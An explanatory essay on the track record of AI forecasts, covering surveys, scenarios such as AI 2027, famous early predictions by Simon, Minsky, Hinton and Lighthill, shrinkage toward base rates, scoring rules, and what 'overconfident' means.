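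Earlier surveys have a more mixed record. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander treats AI as an exception to the usual rules of forecasting, but his earlier Asterisk article, *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged that AI researchers had got the overall pace of progress "just right". It compared 32 milestones from a survey of 352 AI scientists with what had happened about six years later. Researchers in a 2022 survey did worse on some near-term milestones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that a few months before ChatGPT appeared, they thought AI was years away from writing a high school history essay. The wording of such questions and how researchers interpret them also affect the dates they give.

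### Would shrinkage have helped?

The AI Digest survey gives a starting value for every question, which makes it possible to test shrinking forecasts toward no change. The test uses the starting value as the base rate and a weight of 0.5, so each forecast moves halfway back to its starting value on a log scale. For example, a revenue forecast of $16 billion with a starting value of $4.7 billion becomes √(4.7 × 16), or $8.7 billion. Benchmark percentages use the log-odds scale instead.

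| Question | Median forecast | Moved halfway to no change | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.82 | 1.13 | Worse |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% | 81% | Better |
| Cybench | 62% | 48% | 82% | Worse |
| OSWorld | 60% | 41% | 73% | Worse |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 31% | 41% | Worse |
| Revenue | $16 billion | $8.7 billion | $30.4 billion | Worse |
| Public concern | 2% | 0.95% | 0.625% | Better |

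Shrinking the revenue forecast toward no change makes it too low by a factor of 3.5 instead of 1.9. Shrinking the public-concern forecast improves it from 3.2 times too high to 1.5 times too high. Opinion surveys had given respondents little reason to expect a rise in public concern, so no change was a sensible default. It was the wrong base rate for revenue and benchmark scores, which had been climbing for years.

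A trend baseline would have done better for revenue. By Todd's earlier count, revenue at the leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024. Repeating that growth from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $20.5 billion, so moving the $16 billion forecast toward the trend would have raised it. Starting from the outdated figure of $4.7 billion gives $15 billion, which would not have improved the forecast, so an accurate starting figure mattered as much as the choice of baseline.

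The pace figures for *AI 2027* are a similar test. If a quantity grows exponentially, the pace equals the weight that would have corrected the forecast in hindsight. For example, if a forecast has a quantity growing tenfold in a year and reality moves at 0.75 of that pace, the quantity grows 10^0.75, or 5.6-fold. That is the forecast shrunk toward no change with a weight of 0.75. Overall, reality moved at 0.65 to 0.9 of the pace in *AI 2027*, so its forecasts needed modest shrinkage. The AI Digest revenue forecast needed a weight of about 1.5, which means extremizing it, or moving it further from no change.

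These weights were calculated after the outcomes were known, and seven questions from one survey are far too few to estimate a weight for future forecasts. But the test suggests that shrinking every AI forecast toward its base rate by the same proportion would have made the bold scenario more accurate and the cautious median less accurate.

### Todd's hedge between two trends

Todd's early forecasts were too slow. In early 2025, he says, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or revert to the earlier pace, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend. He also says he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

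Hedging of this kind is shrinkage toward the older trend, and it was reasonable at the time. At METR's doubling times, time horizons grow by a factor of 3.6 in a year on the old trend and 17 on the fast one. A forecast halfway between them on a log scale is 7.9, which is off by a factor of 2.2 whichever trend continues. A forecast that follows one trend is exactly right if that trend continues and off by a factor of 4.7 if the other does. If both trends are equally likely, hedging halves the expected squared error on the log scale.

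The gap between the trends widens with the horizon. After two years they differ by a factor of 22, and the hedge is wrong by a factor of 4.7. Even a good hedge can miss badly once, so a single miss doesn't show that the forecaster should have been bolder. But staying at the halfway point after a year of evidence for the fast trend would have been a mistake, and Todd says he had corrected his forecast by the end of 2025.

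He also underrated how much progress a small change in a low benchmark score represents, an error unrelated to hedging. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to treat it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

### Is AI an exception to the usual rules?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran contests on benchmark progress from 2021 to 2023, and performance on the MATH benchmark was far higher than forecasters had thought likely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, professional forecasters made the largest errors and kept underestimating progress in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports the opposite ranking, with experts further off than forecasters, but both reviews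 found that the predictions were too low.

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that one cause may be practice on short-range questions, which may teach forecasters to expect slower change than most people do. This habit works well for elections and treaties over a few months, but could work badly for anything that grows exponentially.

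Counting each miss separately overstates the evidence, because many of them share a cause. Results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad all depended on how quickly language models improved. If the four tournament outcomes had been independent, superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would be strong evidence that their methods fail on AI. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, 2.3%. For domain experts, the two figures are 1 in 500 and 8.6%.

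So a single surprise about language models could plausibly explain the experts' record. That explanation is less plausible for the superforecasters, who gave the combined result about a 1 in 43 chance even on the most generous assumption. LEAP and Todd later missed a second surprise, the rapid gains from reasoning models that began in late 2024. Two surprises in the same direction are suggestive, but they are much weaker evidence than dozens of separate missed questions would be.

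Some forecasts were also too high or too early. The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern and scores on SWE-bench Verified, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred, and the State of AI Report's predictions were often early. The largest underestimates were for benchmark scores and revenue that were already growing fast, whereas a general inability to forecast AI should have produced large errors in every area. The forecasters who made these underestimates mostly assumed slower growth than recent data supported. That was a poor choice of reference class, and it doesn't show that moving forecasts toward a good one would fail.

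A forecaster could also correct for the pattern of underestimation. Revisions to a well-calibrated forecast should be as likely to go up as down, because someone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. LEAP's panellists have, on average, revised upward. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. In nine months the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. But one revision after one run of good results is too little to establish a pattern, and a forecaster who adds a large correction could overshoot if progress slows.

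### Whose long-range views to trust

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Short-range accuracy is therefore no reason to give more weight to the long-range forecasts of either the worried or the unworried participants.

No one can test whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy until the long-range questions resolve, so this result doesn't show that it fails to. The result is also a weak test for AI in particular, because each participant's score covered hydrogen prices and bioweapons as well as AI, and skill may not carry over between subjects. Tetlock found that subject experts beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders.

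The AI Digest survey compared how people with different long-range views scored on AI questions alone. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 had an average accuracy score of −0.014 on the five benchmarks, and those who expected them later averaged +0.059. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

People with very different AGI timelines can agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. They disagree largely about whether high benchmark scores mean that AI is close to doing real jobs, so both could forecast next year's FrontierMath score perfectly without settling the dispute. Revenue is a better test, because someone who thinks benchmarks overstate usefulness should expect slower revenue growth. Revenue in 2025 was closer to the forecasts of people who expected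 fast progress, although nearly everyone's forecast was too low.

A forecaster who is accurate about one part of AI may also be less accurate about another. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026) writes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that its technical forecasts held up, including those about chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Its political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts mostly didn't. Nardo argues that politics and the economy will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so Kokotajlo's technical record may be a poor guide to how well he can forecast the next five years.

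More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would be nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. A "no" would be only about 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts', so it would be almost no evidence about which group to believe.

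## Overconfident extremes in long-range AI predictions

Some of the best-known predictions about AI treated a milestone as almost certain by a given date, or as almost certainly out of reach. Many were wrong. Several are also now misquoted, and the original wording shows more clearly what went wrong.

### Near-certain arrival

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People often date the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a review for Open Philanthropy, traces it to a 1960 essay about whether machines would manage companies. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's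 predictions about work had held up remarkably well. But Simon was wrong about what machines would be capable of by 1980. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

Marvin Minsky may not have made his most famous forecast. In the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and a researcher who had shown Darrach around said that Darrach had invented other quotations. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky did write in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's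 realm". That forecast was also too early, but it allowed 25 or 30 years.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though according to The New Republic he added that it might be ten. Ten years have now passed. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, and Fortune (2026) treats the profession as evidence that warnings of mass job losses may be oversold. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists* reports that Hinton says he meant only image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

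The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton speak, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which required much more to be true. AI had to read scans better than people, hospitals had to have no other use for radiologists, and both had to happen before new students finished training. The New Republic's writer was a third-year college student in 2016 and still only a second-year resident eight years later. A student who followed the advice was betting on what radiology would be like in the late 2020s and for decades afterwards. The writer knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

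Company leaders have made similar claims about much shorter periods. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly collection, includes Elon Musk's 2024 prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and grades it mostly false. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence would come that year or "next year for sure". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The collection grades this false "in the relevant sense", because line counts are a poor measure of who did the work. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes. On that evidence, Amodei's prediction was early by a year or more about the quantity of code, and further off about how much of the work AI would do.

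Most of the graded predictions for 2025 overestimated AI, partly because people who expect little to happen in the next year seldom announce it.

### Near-certain absence

The best-known pessimistic verdict came from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's view of AI. After studying the field for two months, Lighthill (1972) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach" and that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted. He thought a general-purpose problem solver was "as remote as ever". His report helped persuade the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

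Lighthill was wrong about handwriting, since banks were using software to read handwritten cheques by the 1990s. His claim about general intelligence was narrower than its reputation suggests. He reported a common view among people who had studied the field, that no one should expect general learning systems with large stores of knowledge in the 20th century. That view was correct. He also quoted letters from respected scientists who expected an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s, or machines smarter than people by 2000, and he was right to doubt them. He refused to speculate beyond 2000, so anyone who used his report as evidence about the 2020s was extending a 28-year forecast to 50 years.

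Some more recent pessimistic forecasts have failed sooner. In 2016 the median AI researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. That median implies about a 13% chance by 2026 if the yearly chance was constant, and less if researchers expected it to rise. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by then. Jessica Taylor predicted in 2023 that by 2025 language models would still fail at some easy word puzzles of a certain kind, and later graded the prediction false. But Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no system would solve more than four tasks on a list drawn from a bet about AI.

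### What the old predictions have in common

These failures may not be enough to support a base rate such as "predictions of human-level AI come too early". In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a pattern in a collection of published predictions. More than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's.

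A later version of that collection has 65 forecasts, and Muehlhauser found them too alike to support strong conclusions. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three were published between 1971 and 1992. People who had no date in mind, or thought the question silly, mostly didn't publish a forecast.

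In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. These answers represent the field better than the predictions of Simon and Minsky, who were famous but less cautious than most of their colleagues. Readers who discount today's forecasts because "the experts" were wrong in the 1960s are relying on a handful of quotations.

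A forecast date that keeps receding isn't always a mistake. Asterisk describes "Platt's law", which holds that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. Someone who believes the chance is a constant 2.3% per year should say "30 years" every year until it happens. A forecast that stays at 30 years is a sign of trouble when the forecaster claims to be following progress toward a goal, because progress should bring the date closer. Between the researcher surveys of 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if it had stayed the same number of years away.

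### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters also give ranges that are too narrow. I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, guessed in 1959 that if anyone built a really useful artificial brain within a century, it would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1970 he predicted a machine far beyond human intellect around 1994, give or take ten years. The centre of his range had moved 15 years later in 11 years, a bigger shift than either range allowed for.

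John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, went to the other extreme in 1977 with "five to 500 years". A range that wide is likely to contain the right answer, but it can still be informative. If McCarthy had thought success equally likely in each doubling of the wait, such as 5 to 10 years and 10 to 20 years, his median would have been 50 years, or 2027, with about a 30% chance of success by 1997.

In 2022 Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, asked AI researchers for the date by which they saw a 10% chance of each of 32 milestones being reached. Asterisk reports that nine had been reached by the following year, eight of them before their 10% dates. Counting only those nine exaggerates the error, because milestones reached within a year are bound to be the early ones, so the fair comparison is eight out of all 32. If the researchers had been well calibrated, only about three of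 the 32 would ever have been reached before their 10% dates, so they were still far too confident that progress would be slow.

Those eight aren't independent. ChatGPT alone, released three months after the survey, accounted for five of the nine. Researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years. Three others had happened before the survey began, including a computer's victory over poker champions in 2019, which the median respondent expected in 2027. Some researchers evidently didn't know about recent work outside their own specialty.

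Sometimes a group is provably overconfident before the outcome is known. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who surveyed people about the future of AI, found their 90% confidence ranges so narrow that at most half of the respondents could be right. For example, if half of a group is 90% sure that some milestone will come between 2027 and 2030, and the other half is 90% sure that it will come between 2035 and 2060, at least half of the group will be wrong whatever happens. Their average confidence is therefore at least 40 points too high. This test doesn't show who is wrong, and a group whose ranges all overlap can still be wrong.

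### Answers that depend on the wording

Grace's 2016 survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. The median researcher expected machines to do "every task" better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When asked about every occupation instead, researchers gave a median of 2138. The second date is 77 years later, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Researchers in the 2023 survey described earlier also gave answers more than 60 years apart.

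The occupation question followed a list of specific jobs, which may have made respondents think of hard cases. Asterisk argues that most researchers had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot. Many of them worked on computer vision or robot arms and had never thought about the question in those terms.

The survey also asked some people for the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and others for the chance by a fixed year. The two sets of answers should be consistent. For one image-recognition task, researchers asked for a year said 2020, while those asked for a chance gave 50% by 2026. If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance by 2020 implies about an 82% chance by 2026.

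Neither wording is clearly right, so quoting one median as "what experts think" hides most of the uncertainty. A forecaster who wants a single figure from the 2016 survey could take the midpoint of 45 and 122 years on a log scale, which is 74 years, or 2090. But a range around 2090 should include at least 2061 and 2138. If an expert's answer changes by 77 years when the question is reworded, a 90% range only a decade wide is not credible.

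### Trusting a single model

Extreme probabilities often come from an argument that would justify them if it were sound. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, early AI researchers believed that a program that could play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. On that view, anyone confident that computers would master chess could be just as confident that they would master other intellectual tasks. Computers did master chess, but the programs that did it could do almost nothing else.

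A forecaster can allow for this by asking what they would believe if the argument failed. Let p be the probability the model gives, ε the chance that the model is wrong, and b the probability the forecaster would fall back on in that case:

forecast = (1 − ε) × p + ε × b

Suppose a model gives an event a 99% probability, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the fallback probability is 30%. The combined forecast is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 92%. This is the linear mix used earlier for shrinkage, with a weight of 0.9 on the model.

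Greater certainty within the model barely raises the forecast. If the model gave 100%, the forecast would be 93%. To justify even 99% overall, the forecaster would need a model that gives 100% and has at most about a 1 in 70 chance of being wrong. The formula also sets a floor on low forecasts. A model that gives 1% leads to a forecast of 3.9%, mostly because the model might be wrong.

Neither the fallback probability b nor the weight on it, ε, comes from data, so a forecaster can choose them to get any answer. Track records help a little in setting ε. In the IARPA tournament, people who claimed complete certainty were right 84% of the time. With b at 30%, that corresponds to an ε of about 23%, though most of those questions closed within months.

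Sempere suspects that in AI the correct hypothesis is often missing from the forecaster's list, and gives the rise of large language models as an example. Lighthill's report also seems to have missed one. He thought that programs succeeded only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the subject, and that the explosive growth in the number of combinations would defeat general learning. He had good evidence for that in 1972, but he didn't consider what learning from huge amounts of data might do. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been more open to other approaches. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple function. Modern neural networks fit that description fairly well. Shannon still thought machines smarter than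 people were a long way off.

### Detailed scenarios

Each detail added to a story can only make it less likely, yet a vivid story can seem more likely than a vague one. If a scenario makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten come true is 11%. Claims in a good scenario support one another, which raises the figure. If each of the ten has a 93% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all come true is 48%.

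Daniel Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a complete story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims. He wrote his 2021 scenario by making a best guess about the next year, then adding another guess on top of it, and the result came closer to reality than he had expected. He foresaw training runs costing over $100 million, assistants that browse the web, and a dispute over chip exports to China, though he expected the dispute in 2024 and it began in 2022. He also predicted that the chip shortage would ease and that political groups would retreat to separate technologies by 2026, but neither happened.

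Even a successful scenario, then, had important parts that a reader should not have relied on. Collier returned to it because 2026 had arrived, and Kokotajlo was by then well known for *AI 2027*. People are less likely to revisit scenarios by less prominent writers, so one success is weak evidence of how often such scenarios come close. Kokotajlo says writing scenarios is useful because it exposes gaps in an argument and raises questions that a list of probabilities would miss.

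### What an extreme forecast costs

The log score gives a price for moving from 10% to 1%. If the event doesn't happen, the bolder forecast improves the score from 0.105 to 0.010, a gain of 0.095. If it does happen, the score worsens from 2.30 to 4.61, a loss of 2.30, which is 24 times as large. The bolder forecast pays only if the true chance q satisfies

q × 2.30 < (1 − q) × 0.095

which means q must be below about 4%. Under the Brier score the break-even point is 5.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

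The forecaster whose model gives 1% but who allows for a 10% chance of error does best by forecasting 3.9%. Forecasting 1% is no better for them than forecasting 10%, because 3.9% is almost exactly the break-even point between the two.

Overconfident forecasts can look good for a long time. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. Forecasters who say 0% will have a better record than those who say 2% until a pandemic happens, which takes 50 years on average. There is a two-thirds chance that they will still be ahead after 20 years. Over 50 years with one pandemic, the Brier score hardly separates the two groups, with total penalties of 1.00 for those who always said 0% and 0.98 for those who always said 2%. The log score gives the first group an infinite penalty.

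### When an extreme forecast is justified

Some events are very unlikely, and a forecaster who never goes below 10% discards that information. Saying 10% when the true chance is 1% adds 0.07 to the expected log loss, while saying 1% when the true chance is 10% adds 0.14. The first error is penalized about half as much, but very unlikely events are much more common on most lists of questions. Overestimating their chances also distorts decisions. A precaution that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent is worth buying if the chance of that loss is 10%, but not if it is 1%.

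The model-error formula allows an extreme forecast when the fallback is also extreme. The fallback probability that AI will do every job by next month is close to zero, because many different arguments lead to that answer. ε could therefore be large without changing the forecast much. Hinton's claim had no such support, since hospitals and training schedules gave separate reasons to doubt it.

Muehlhauser's guess about what he would have believed in the 1960s suggests how someone might justify a firm view. He thinks he might have believed the hype after under 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have agreed with Shannon and other doubters, especially if he had read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI. He admits he can't know this, because he read Dreyfus with fifty years of hindsight.

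### What people mean by "overconfident"

Arguments about extreme forecasts are often confused because people use the word in different ways. Eli Lifland, posting as elifland, listed six.

| Possible meaning | Example | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A probability too far from 50% | 99% for something that deserves 80% | Outcomes of many similar forecasts |
| A probability that is too high | 20% for something that deserves 1% | Outcomes of many similar forecasts |
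| Arrogance | A founder who sees a 40% chance of failure when it is 95% | How similar start-ups did |
| Unwillingness to change one's mind | A forecast that ignores good arguments | Whether it moves with new evidence |
| A distribution that is wrong somewhere | 50% for AGI by 2030 when it should be 10% | Evidence about those particular years |
| Too far from a base rate or from better-informed people | 50% when the reference class gives 5% | Whether that reference class fits |

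A forecast can be called overconfident because its probability is too high or because it is too far from 50%, and these meanings can conflict. Lowering a forecast from 20% to 1% corrects a probability that is too high, but moves it further from 50%. In the second sense, a critic who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2030 can be more overconfident than a forecaster who gives it 50%. As Lifland points out, every distribution gives a very low probability to some range of years, so a critic can always find something in it to call overconfident. The charge is useful only if the critic names the years and gives a better probability, which the forecaster can dispute and which can later be scored against what happened.
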